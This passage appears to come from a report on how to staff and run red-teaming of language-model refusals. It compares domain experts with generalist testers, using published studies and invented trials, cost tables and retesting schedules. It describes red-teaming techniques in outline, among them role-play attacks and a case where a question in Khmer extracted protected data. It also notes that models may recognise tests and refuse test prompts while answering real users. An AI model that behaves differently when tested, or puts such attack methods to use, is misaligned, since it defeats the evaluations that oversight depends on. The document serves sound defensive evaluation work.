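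The best-known early test by generalists is reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers, mostly $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, to try to get its models to say harmful things. The models are now outdated, but the 38,961 attacks are enough to show how crowdworkers like these behave.

The crowd found kinds of attack that its organisers hadn't expected, including small clusters about animal cruelty and subtle attempts to elicit misinformation. Reviewers who sorted a sample of the attacks under 20 labels often chose "other", so the crowd had gone beyond the listed harms.

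But about 50 of the roughly 320 workers produced around 80% of the attacks, averaging over 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some workers earned more by finishing conversations quickly, so they filled in a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another, and hundreds of attacks like these test hardly more of a domain than a single attack does.

The crowdworkers also missed whole subjects. The models' training data included computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks asking for a harmful program. They suggest that more domain experts might have tried some. Anthropic staff found another kind of attack that the crowdworkers hadn't, asking the model to play a malevolent character. The instructions were deliberately open-ended, so nobody had told the crowdworkers to try either kind of attack.

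Ganguli and colleagues also doubted whether the crowdworkers could judge technical attacks. A worker who asked how to make a bomb or an illegal drug had to say how successful the attack was, but might not have known enough about weapons or chemistry to tell. The researchers had no information about the workers' expertise. They suggest asking specialist organisations to test such domains.

People also disagreed about what counted as success on non-technical subjects. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on a five-point scale. The chance-corrected agreement between them and the original testers was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. One crowdworker may therefore report a gap that another wouldn't consider a gap.

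More recent public exercises have been better organised, but few tested whether the public can find gaps that nobody had listed. Kennedy and colleagues describe one held in autumn 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Participants tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. Only the first task has much to do with safety, and the paper mostly describes the exercise's design and reports hardly any results.

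Gray Swan's much larger competition had the same limitation. Its organisers chose 44 harmful behaviours, and participants tried to produce them. They succeeded an average of about 1,400 times per behaviour, which is strong evidence that the models' defences were weak, but the results provide no evidence about behaviours the organisers left out.

### Singapore's 2024 challenge

IMDA's challenge comes closest to comparing experts with generalists, because experts and then a larger online group looked for the same kinds of bias. The experts met in Singapore in November 2024, and the online group took part in December, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Trained annotators checked the answers that each group flagged as biased.

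| | Experts | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 308 |
| Countries | 9 | 7 |
| Languages | 9 | 10 |
| Time available | Half a day, in person | Any time over 12 days |
| Answers flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Answers accepted by annotators | 1,335 (60.4%) | 1,887 (60.8%) |
| Accepted answers per person | 25 | 6 |

The experts look four times as productive, in far less time. IMDA reports an even higher average for them, about 30 accepted answers each. That figure would fit if the 54 people included the nine national annotators.

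This wasn't a controlled comparison. The experts had set aside the day, had trained for the event, and were competing in the same room. An online participant could stop after flagging two answers in one session, so the online group's low average may reflect commitment more than ability. The experts had also discussed the biases in workshops beforehand and brought at least ten examples each. The countries and languages differed, and the online group may have included some linguists and sociologists.

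The similar acceptance rates suggest that online participants could recognise a biased answer about as well as the experts, at least by the annotators' standards. But the rate depended heavily on language. Annotators accepted 49.2% of the experts' flagged answers in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. If the online group tested more in regional languages, its overall rate could match the experts' even if its rate was lower in every language.

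The results also don't show which group searched more widely. IMDA broke down only the experts' results by kind of bias, and a total of 1,887 accepted answers could include many examples of the same few stereotypes. Both groups also worked from a list of biases that the experts had helped to write. If the experts' main contribution was adding caste to that list, the online participants benefited too, so comparing the two groups can't measure that contribution.

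The scoring may have broadened the experts' search. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025) explains that participants earned points for finding many harmful answers with few prompts, covering more topics, and using distinctive approaches. Without points for variety, a panel might have kept using whatever worked first.

Local knowledge matters for judging answers. Thai testers gave a model an idiom about an old hen and a mother snakehead fish, and falsely explained that it describes a stubborn older woman. The model repeated the insult. The idiom usually describes someone made clever by experience, so only a reader who knew it could have recognised the mistake.

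People who knew the culture still disagreed, however. The annotators rejected or disputed about four in ten of the answers the experts had flagged. In one case, a model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. A tester flagged this for leaving out other regions, but IMDA's report points out that many people in India look for a partner from a similar background. Annotators also struggled to sort borderline answers into "harmful" and "not harmful". In a domain like this, the judgments of an expert panel may need as much checking as those of a crowd.

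IMDA ran another challenge in 2026 but didn't repeat the comparison. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to make applications reveal protected data.

### Assigned topics and matched testers

A crowd can cover a chosen subject if its organisers assign the topics. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 conversations with a Google model. A program wrote each tester's instructions, which named a rule to get the model to break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of user to imitate. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women. Within these instructions, testers chose the topic of conversation.

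To see where testers' attention went, Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of their conversations with three other sets: Ganguli and colleagues' attacks, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They grouped all of them by meaning into 20 clusters. Their counts give these shares:

| Subject | STAR | Ganguli and colleagues | DEF CON | Flagged by real users |
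|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 41.7% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14.2% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Crime and malicious acts | 4.1% | 36.1% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 13.5% |

Assigning topics worked. STAR's testers spent much more of their effort on bias and medicine, which their instructions covered, than the other two red teams did. STAR's testers also spread their attacks fairly evenly across the groups they were told to target, except for a few groups from which the researchers couldn't recruit enough testers.

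Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than specific ones, but their counts don't show that specific instructions give broader coverage either. Applying the evenness measure for red-team reports to the 20 clusters gives scores of 0.76 for STAR, 0.79 for Ganguli and colleagues' crowd and 0.85 for DEF CON. STAR's organisers wanted to concentrate on certain harms, so its lower score fits that aim. A team that already has a list of subtopics can use specific instructions, as STAR did, to make sure generalists test all of them.

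The last two rows of the table are evidence against the claim that generalists behave like ordinary users. Conversations about advice and recommendations made up 30% of what real users flagged, but about 1% or less of what any red team tried. Some difference is unsurprising, because users may flag an answer for being useless, while the red teams were looking for harm. Still, people who know they are red-teaming seem to make different requests than people who just want help. Search data, which Draelos and colleagues used, is probably a better source of ordinary questions.

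STAR also tested whether testers do better when they belong to the group under attack. It treats the experience of belonging to that group as a form of expertise, since people usually know the insults aimed at them. Members of the targeted group carried out half the attacks on that group, and outsiders carried out the rest. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members got it to break any rule, assigned or not, in 41%, compared with 35% for outsiders, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

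Group membership made more difference to how people judged the conversations. Annotators from the targeted group thought the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. For other annotators, the paper's text gives 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%, and the tables' figures fit the separate results for each rule much better. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the rates were 50% for group members and about 40% for others. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a gap small enough that it could be chance.

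The annotators' explanations suggest why they differed. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to mention a disclaimer or a refusal when they judged an answer acceptable, which suggests that people who know less about a subject rely more on how an answer sounds. Counting an answer as a refusal because it begins with a warning is the same mistake. Weidinger and colleagues found these patterns by reading a sample of explanations, so this evidence is weaker than the percentages.

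A higher rate of flagging doesn't prove that members of the group were right, because there is no independent answer to check them against. Matched annotators also didn't agree closely with one another. STAR assigned medical professionals and fact-checkers to the rules in their fields and, where possible, group members to rules about groups, but chance-corrected agreement on whether the model had broken a rule was only 0.47.

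STAR's results suggest that expertise matters more for judging a model's answer than for eliciting it. That could be less true in technical domains. An outsider can write an attack based on racist stereotypes almost as easily as a member of the targeted group, because most adults know some of them. But in biology, thinking of the request may be the hardest part, since few adults could name a dangerous laboratory procedure.

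### Who counts as an expert

Many of these studies don't separate subject knowledge from skill at using AI. According to IMDA's evaluation report, its experts were mainly specialists in culture and language, and IMDA didn't expect them to know how to test a model. But the organisations that sent Japan's six participants included the country's AI Safety Institute, a research centre for large language models and the Japan Deep Learning Association (University of Tokyo, 2024). Some of the experts' success may therefore have come from knowing how models behave.

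The generalists weren't all beginners either. After the NIST exercise, the organisers picked the red team for a second event from its 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues emphasise the range of backgrounds in that team, but its members had also just shown they were good at breaking models. In Ganguli and colleagues' crowd, some workers were consistently much more effective than others. A team hiring generalists could therefore give candidates a short trial and keep the best. This would probably help more than recruiting a larger crowd.

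Experts can know a subject well without knowing where a model will fail in it, as RefusalBench's designers found when models refused so many of their control prompts. But BioTIER's specialists did think to list CA-1, which is the best evidence that experts can find a serious gap in refusals. It doesn't show that generalists would have missed the gap, because nobody seems to have asked them to search the same domain.

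Some knowledge that helps testers, such as knowing a language, doesn't depend on their profession. In IMDA's 2026 challenge, extracting protected data from one application took 58 techniques and over an hour in English, but in Khmer the application revealed the data as soon as someone asked whether it knew any special words. This was a single case, and it concerned leaked data rather than refusals. But if a model's refusals fail only in Khmer, a Khmer speaker with no scientific training is more likely to notice than a virologist who speaks only English.

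## Comparing an expert panel with a generalist team

A team can run a small trial to learn whether experts or generalists find more gaps in its domain. The trial should keep everything except the testers the same, because the two groups in IMDA's Singapore challenge differed in too many other ways to settle the question.

### Running a fair trial

Both groups should test the same version of the model through the same interface, with the same system prompt, filters, instructions and amount of time. They should also work in the same week, because developers sometimes change a filter after release. If one group earns bonuses for finding something new, the other should too. In an open search, neither group should see the taxonomy beforehand.

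Testers log every request and report each answer they think the model should have refused to give. An organiser then pools the reports, removes names and puts them in a standard format. Subject experts from outside both groups decide which reports are genuine, which describe the same gap, and how serious each gap is. These judges shouldn't know which group a report came from. Professional jargon may reveal the group, so the organiser can test the blinding by asking the judges to guess. The blinding has failed if they do much better than chance.

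The comparison should count the distinct gaps each team finds. A tester who gets forty versions of the same fake invoice from the model has found one gap. The judges also need a written severity scale before they start. In the invented fraud example, they call a gap serious if the answers would let someone with no experience carry out the fraud.

### Counting testers instead of prompts

In the invented example, each team has four people, who work alone for ten hours each. The experts find nine, seven, five and three gaps, an average of 6. The generalists find eight, five, four and two, an average of 4.75. Some teammates find the same gaps, so the experts find 13 distinct gaps in total and the generalists find nine.

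Each tester's whole search counts as a single trial, even though it may include hundreds of prompts. Counting each prompt as a separate result would make a small difference between the teams look certain. Kaur treats a second search as independent only if it starts afresh, for example with a different operator, and uses no information from the first. By that standard, the fraud trial has eight independent results, but it would have had only two if the members of each team had shared their notes as they went.

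Eight results are too few to rule out chance. These eight people can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and in 21 of them the first group's individual scores add up to at least the experts' 24, so randomly assigned labels would produce a lead at least this large 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.25 gaps per person, the trial would need about 65 people per side. Eight per side would be enough if the true difference were four gaps per person. With three per side, even a result in which every expert beat every generalist would happen by chance one time in 20.

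Most companies can't recruit 65 fraud investigators. They can still run the smaller trial, which may find useful gaps, but they shouldn't use it to claim that one kind of tester is better.

### Separating domain knowledge from attack skill

Fraud investigators and specialists in attacking AI differ in two ways at once, so a trial between them can't show which difference mattered. A two-by-two design recruits people with both kinds of skill, with either one alone, and with neither. Suppose the average number of gaps per person came out like this (the figures are invented):

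| | No attack skill | Attack skill |
|---|---|---|
| No domain knowledge | 4 | 5 |
| Domain knowledge | 6 | 9 |

Domain knowledge helps people who can't attack models find two more gaps, and people who can attack them find four more. A trial that compared only people with both skills to people with neither would show a difference of five gaps, but not how much each skill contributed.

Few people have both skills, but attack skill can partly be taught. The organisers could randomly choose half the investigators and half the other testers and give them a day's training in attacks. Random choice matters because investigators who already experiment with AI models may be unusually curious, and curiosity could help them find gaps regardless of what they know about attacks.

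If attack skill seems to make a large difference, some of the reported gaps may be jailbreaks, so the judges should have someone repeat the requests in plain words.

### A controlled comparison from usability testing

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, ran a similar study on a different task. In a heuristic evaluation, people inspect a product and list everything that breaks accepted principles of good design. Nielsen gave 64 people the same printed transcript of a bank customer trying to move $1,000 between accounts by pressing buttons on a telephone. The transcript contained 16 known problems, such as making the customer enter the amount in cents.

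| Group | People | Share of all 16 problems found by an average person | Major problems | Minor problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: computer science students | 31 | 22% | 29% | 15% |
| Usability specialists | 19 | 41% | 46% | 36% |
| Double specialists: usability and telephone systems | 14 | 60% | 61% | 59% |

The differences between neighbouring groups were far too large to be due to chance. Most of the double specialists' advantage over the ordinary specialists came from five problems closely tied to telephones, such as reading out the number to press before saying what it does. Double specialists detected those five problems 73% of the time on average, compared with 32% for ordinary specialists. On the other 11 problems, the rates were 54% and 45%. Knowing the product helped people notice problems specific to it, but made them only a little better at finding the others.

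The novices did better on the most serious problems. More than half of them noticed each of the three worst, so a group of five would almost certainly catch all three. This is a good argument for using generalists when the worst failures are also the most obvious, but it is weaker when testing refusals, because a serious gap may be in a subject most people have never heard of.

Testers within a group also differ in how many problems they find, and the differences seem to last. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) reports a correlation of 0.57 between the numbers of problems that the same people found in two separate evaluations. In a trial with four testers per team, one very good tester could therefore be enough to put either team ahead.

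The analogy between Nielsen's study and refusal testing fails in several places. If usability training corresponds to attack skill and telephone experience to domain knowledge, the study had no group with domain knowledge alone, which is the group most like a panel of fraud investigators who have never tested a model. The study shows that product knowledge helps people who already know how to inspect a product, but not whether it helps people who don't.

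Nielsen's evaluators could also see everything they were evaluating on one page. A tester looking for topic gaps has to think of a request before there is anything to inspect, and domain knowledge may help more with that than with reading a transcript. In Nielsen's study, something counted as a problem if it broke one of the usability field's own principles, which the specialists had studied and the novices hadn't. Fraud experts would have a similar advantage if the judges shared their profession's idea of what is serious.

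### What the instructions change

Giving both teams the same instructions doesn't make the instructions neutral. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and some didn't define what counted as harmful.

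The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of precision. For example, the broadest version for physical harm specified only physical harm, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular poison. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. A language model wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them automatically against five target models, for a total of 22,500. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

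| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / at middle precision / narrowly | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |

The effect of narrowing the instructions depended on the type of harm. The success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for loss of autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm it fell and then rose to 22.7%, which explains the whole rebound in the overall average. On GLM-5.2, the largest target in the main experiment, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and narrow ones 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious danger triggers refusals, while broad instructions let the attacker move to subjects the model is less likely to refuse.

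The results for examples and definitions are less secure. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and its precision themselves, but whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from. The originals also differ in many other ways, so those two comparisons could reflect other differences between them. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and a repeat with a frontier model has the same problem because it uses the same five originals.

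A bigger difficulty for planning a human trial is that the attackers were models, and people may respond differently to the same instructions. A definition of harm, for example, might make a language model more cautious but could help a person understand the job. The experiment also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different gaps they found. Examples could raise the success rate by giving the attacker something to copy, but copying is a poor way to find new gaps.

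For an open search, it seems sensible for the instructions to name the domain broadly, explain what counts as a finding, and leave out worked examples, which would lead both teams to search the same places. The organisers should publish the instructions. If they can recruit enough testers, they could also write two versions and split each team between them to see whether the wording affects which team does better.

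### When success rates can be compared

Many red-teaming studies would compare the two teams by the share of their attempts that succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons are sound only if the rates measure quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and measure them accurately (measurement validity).

Their example of the first kind of failure is a study in which one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The first method produced 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The rival had a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is

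1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

The first method could have won just by making more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an old model, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best elaborate attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though that study used a different judge.

In the fraud trial, a generalist might try every idea thirty times and an expert might try each once. Their success rates would then measure different things, whether calculated per prompt or per idea. If the judges retest every gap in the same way, counting the distinct gaps each tester finds in a fixed time is a fairer measure, because testers can use that time as they like.

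For the second condition, let t be the share of real successes that a judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Then

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two AI systems that are equally vulnerable, each with a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of each system's answers but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

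A judge that misses technical gaps could make the experts look worse than the generalists even if both teams' reports are equally accurate. Suppose half of each team's reports are genuine, and the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of the rest. If it recognises 90% of the generalists' everyday gaps but only 60% of the experts' technical ones, it will accept 50% of the generalists' reports and 35% of the experts'. A second expert should therefore recheck a sample of accepted and rejected reports from each team, and the organisers should publish the judge's error rates for each team.

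Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure. A company can fix the gaps that testers find in the model's refusals, even in a badly designed trial, but it can't use that trial to decide whom to hire.

### What each gap costs

In the invented trial, experts cost $200 an hour and generalists $50, so 40 hours cost $8,000 and $2,000. The experts win on gaps per hour and the generalists on gaps per dollar:

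| | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps found | 13 | 9 |
| Hours per gap | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Testers' pay per gap | $615 | $222 |
| Pay plus judging, per gap | $815 | $600 |
| Gaps that only this team found | 9 | 5 |
| Serious gaps found | 6 | 2 |
| Pay plus judging, per serious gap | $1,767 | $2,700 |

Leaving out the cost of checking reports makes cheap testers look cheaper than they are. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which estimates the cost of finding software flaws with AI, assumes that an expert takes half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. That adds $50 to $500 per report, including worthless ones. In the fraud trial, checking takes half an hour at $200 an hour, or $100 per report. This adds $2,600 for the experts' 26 reports and $3,400 for the generalists' 34, which shrinks the generalists' cost advantage from nearly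 threefold to about a third.

Counting only serious gaps reverses the order, making the experts cheaper per gap. The judges rated seven of the 18 gaps as serious, and the generalists found only two of them, at a cost of $2,700 each. If the generalists had found one more, their cost per serious gap would have fallen to $1,800, almost the same as the experts', so a company shouldn't choose its testers based on this difference.

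If the company had hired only the generalists, it would have missed nine gaps, five of them serious, compared with five gaps, one of them serious, if it had hired only the experts. Including pay and judging, the gaps that only the experts found cost $1,178 each and those that only the generalists found cost $1,080 each, so the two teams cost about the same by this measure.

### Discovery curves

The average cost per gap is a poor guide to the cost of finding the next one. A discovery curve plots the number of distinct gaps found against the number of testers or hours, and it nearly always flattens because later testers keep finding the same gaps as earlier ones. The team draws the curve by averaging over every possible order of testers, so its shape doesn't depend on who went first.

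| Tester | New gaps, experts | Pay per new gap | New gaps, generalists | Pay per new gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | $333 | 4.8 | $105 |
| Second | 3.0 | $667 | 1.9 | $261 |
| Third | 2.3 | $889 | 1.3 | $375 |
| Fourth | 1.8 | $1,143 | 1.0 | $500 |

Each new gap from the fourth expert cost more than three times as much as each one from the first, though both experts earned the same. The team can work out the last row without the curve. Seven gaps had only one finder among the four experts, so the last expert adds an average of 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 new gaps. A fifth expert would probably add fewer.

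Nielsen and Landauer fitted such curves to 11 usability studies with the formula

gaps found by i testers = N × [1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ],

where N is the total that this kind of tester could find and λ is the chance that one tester finds any given gap. Two averages are enough for a rough estimate. One expert finds six gaps and a pair finds nine, so λ = 2 − 9 ÷ 6 = 0.5 and N = 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12.

The four experts found 13 gaps, so the estimate is too low. Like capture–recapture, the formula tends to underestimate the total when some gaps are hard for everyone to find.

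The formula is more useful for deciding when to stop. In Nielsen and Landauer's example of a medium-sized software project, the ratio of benefit to cost was highest with four evaluators, but adding more was still worthwhile up to 16. Stopping at four would miss problems worth paying to find. To apply the formula to fraud, a company would have to put a value on closing a gap, which is hard to do except by severity.

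Discovery curves also show why the team that finds more gaps in equal time may not find more for equal money. The experts' $8,000 would pay for 16 generalists. The first four found nine gaps, so the other 12 would need to add only four to match the experts' 13. Whether they could depends on N as well as λ. When Nielsen and Landauer fitted their formula to the telephone study, N was 16 for both groups of specialists but 12 for the novices. All 31 novices missed one of the problems, the transcript's inconsistent use of "press" and "enter".

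## Dividing the work and repeating the tests

A company that can afford both experts and generalists doesn't have to choose between them, because each group is better suited to some parts of the work. One sensible division is:

| Step | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List the subtopics and write the first prompts | Experts | They know of requests that others would leave out |
| Produce many versions of each prompt | Programs | They are fast and cheap |
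| Change the wording, language and setting | Generalists | They ask in ways that experts may not |
| Score the clear answers | Automated judges | There are too many for people to read |
| Score partial answers and a sample of the clear ones | Experts | They can tell whether an answer gives away anything dangerous |
| Search without a list | Experts and generalists | Each group may find gaps that the other misses |
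| Keep each confirmed gap as a permanent test | The company's own staff | A later update may reopen the gap |

Nobody seems to have tested this division as a whole, but the first step has good support, since BioTIER's specialists listed the CA-1 theme that most models answered freely. The case for using programs mainly to expand prompts is getting weaker. OpenAI reported in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated methods produced many attacks but tended to repeat known strategies or invent ones that didn't work. Newer tools such as ASPIRE search more widely, so programs can probably take over some of the rewording and open search too. Experts should still check a sample of the expanded prompts, because if a program has turned a harmful request into a harmless one, the model's answer will look like a gap in its refusals.

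Companies may be using domain experts too little. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites earlier research which found that AI projects often restrict these experts to collecting data and give them little say in design. Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people about red-teaming in China. One was a domain expert, and more than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

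### Turning findings into permanent tests

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI divided the work between its staff and outside testers. Staff chose the first areas to test, based on past problems and what they expected the model to be able to do. The outside testers then narrowed or widened those areas. OpenAI chose which version of the model they would use and gave them instructions and a standard report format. A typical report included the prompt and answer, the category, the level of risk and the reasons for that rating.

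Staff then checked each finding against the company's policies. If a policy covered the finding, they decided whether the model had broken it. If none did, they had to decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave.

Open-ended red-teaming of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI gave GPT-4 some of the testers' prompts as examples and had it write more. A language model prepares requests for DALL-E 3, and a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether that model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable. The team could then repeat the test with little effort after every change. But GPT-4 both wrote the prompts and graded the results, so the test could easily miss a kind of harm that GPT-4 didn't recognise.

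Developers still use both fixed tests and outside specialists. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

The permanent test for a topic gap should include several distinct requests on the subject as well as the prompt that revealed the gap. Testers should also write closely related harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

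### Assigning the next hour of testing

Testers find fewer new gaps as they go on, so the team that did best last month may not be the best choice for next week. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, studied a similar problem in power grids. Operators may have only minutes to find which of more than 100,000 possible faults could bring the system down. Several computer models (the "experts" in the title) produce suggestions of faults to check, and the operators have to decide which model to use next.

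Their rule, called Good-UCB, applies the Good–Turing estimate to each searcher separately. For red-teaming, each team's score would be

score = u ÷ n + C × √(ln(4t) ÷ n).

Here n is the number of prompts the team has sent, u is the number of gaps that only this team has found, and only once, t is the total number of prompts sent by all teams, and C is a constant. The first term estimates the chance that the team's next prompt will reveal a new gap. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for a team that has sent few prompts. The team with the highest score sends the next prompt.

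Suppose the experts have found 20 different gaps in 400 prompts, four of them only once, and the generalists have found 12 in 600 prompts, nine of them only once. The experts have found more so far, but they now keep finding the same gaps. The estimated chance of finding a new gap with the next prompt is 4 ÷ 400 = 1% for the experts and 9 ÷ 600 = 1.5% for the generalists. If the experts send 12 prompts an hour and the generalists send 30, the experts should find about 0.12 new gaps in the next hour and the generalists about 0.45. Dividing these figures by each group's hourly cost gives new gaps per dollar.

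The choice of C can change which group gets the next prompt. With C = 0.5, which Bubeck and colleagues used in their main simulation, the experts score 8.2% and the generalists 7.4%, so the experts would get it, but only because they have sent fewer prompts. With C = 0.02, the experts score 1.3% and the generalists 1.7%, so the generalists get it. Bubeck and colleagues suggest a smaller C when finds are rare, as topic gaps usually are.

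The mathematics depends on assumptions that human testers break. Each expert must draw its suggestions independently from a fixed distribution, but people learn, get tired and follow up on what they have just found. The proofs also assume that no two experts can find the same thing. Bubeck and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when they can:

- The first expert always finds item A.
- The second finds A 40% of the time, B 40% of the time and nothing otherwise.
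- The third finds A 40% of the time, C 40% of the time and nothing otherwise.

Always choosing the expert most likely to find something new means asking the first expert first, which finds 1.4 items on average over two requests. Asking the second and third experts instead finds 1.44. Choosing a red team that reliably finds the most obvious gap has the same problem, since the other teams would probably have found that gap anyway.

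The formal guarantee is also useless at this scale. For two teams and 1,000 prompts, it ensures only that the rule will find at most about 2,900 fewer gaps than the best possible policy.

The simulations are more encouraging. In one, seven experts initially made useful suggestions at rates ranging from 51.2% down to 0.8%. The paper's formulas imply that, with very many items to find, sharing requests equally would take twice as long as the best policy to bring every expert's chance of a new find down to 0.8%. Good-UCB also beat equal sharing in a simulation that broke the assumptions about overlap and distribution. Choosing the wrong team is also a partly self-correcting mistake, because a gap that team misses this week can still be found next week. But these experts were random-number generators, and nobody seems to have tried the rule on red teams.

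A company probably doesn't need the full formula. Each week, it can assign hours according to how many new gaps each team has found per hour over the past few weeks. It should also reserve some hours for every team, perhaps a fifth of the total each, so that a slow start doesn't exclude a team permanently. The old rates may no longer apply when the model changes.

### When to retest

BioTIER's repeat tests show how quickly results can go out of date. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues tested four models again with the same prompts and grading:

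| Model | First test | Harmful prompts refused, first test | Refused on 2 July | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |

Three of the models changed substantially in about seven weeks. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed about the same, but only five weeks had passed since its first test. Each test sent the same 398 prompts ten times, so the changes are much too large to be chance. Within each model, the changes went in the same direction across many themes, which suggests that the developers changed their safeguards broadly. If a single gap had opened or closed, most of the change would have been in one theme.

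A small test can detect a broad change like this. With about 50 prompts before the change and an independent set of about 50 after it, testers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as Gemini's. Detecting a fall as large as Grok's would take about 200 prompts each time. Testers need fewer prompts if they use the same ones both times, because differences between prompts then cancel out. But a weekly check of this size would probably miss a new gap in one subtopic, because finding such a gap takes the full test.

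Testers should therefore run the full test whenever the developer announces a new version, filter, system prompt or tool, or the weekly check shows a clear change. They should also retest a subtopic when someone finds that another company's model has a gap there, because models often share gaps, as they did with CA-1.

The European Commission (2025) sets out a similar mix of scheduled and triggered testing in the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. If a developer deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case, the developer must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update its report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Six months would be too long an interval to catch changes like those in BioTIER, but the Code also calls for lighter tests in between, at points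 the developer chooses.

### Training on the test

A developer that receives a list of failed prompts may train the model to refuse only those prompts. The model will then pass the permanent test, even if it still answers other requests on the same subject.

Testers usually guard against this by holding some prompts back. They give the developer half the prompts for the repair and use the rest to check it. If the repaired model refuses 58 of 60 shared prompts but only 35 of 60 held-out ones, it has mostly learned to refuse the prompts it was given rather than the whole subject. The two halves must contain different requests, because the held-out half will be too easy if it only rewords the shared ones. Marshall and colleagues kept a held-out set while developing BioTIER so they could later detect whether developers had trained on the main set.

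Testing a commercial model means sending the held-out prompts to its developer, so they may not stay secret. Under the Code, developers agree not to train on the prompts or answers from outside evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. Outsiders can do little to check this, so testers should replace some of the held-out prompts after each use.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A model could in principle refuse a test prompt that looks familiar but answer an ordinary user who asks for the same thing. This is another reason to have generalists keep rewriting the permanent tests in the language of ordinary users.

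### Publishing a map of gaps

A table of refusal rates by subtopic shows developers what to repair, but it also shows attackers what to ask.

How much a published map would help an attacker depends on what other models answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmful prompts, so someone willing to use it would hardly need a map. A map of more capable models would be more dangerous, because their answers may be more useful. In July, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together answered about 60% of the harmful prompts, more than any of them did alone. A map would show which of the three to ask about each subject.

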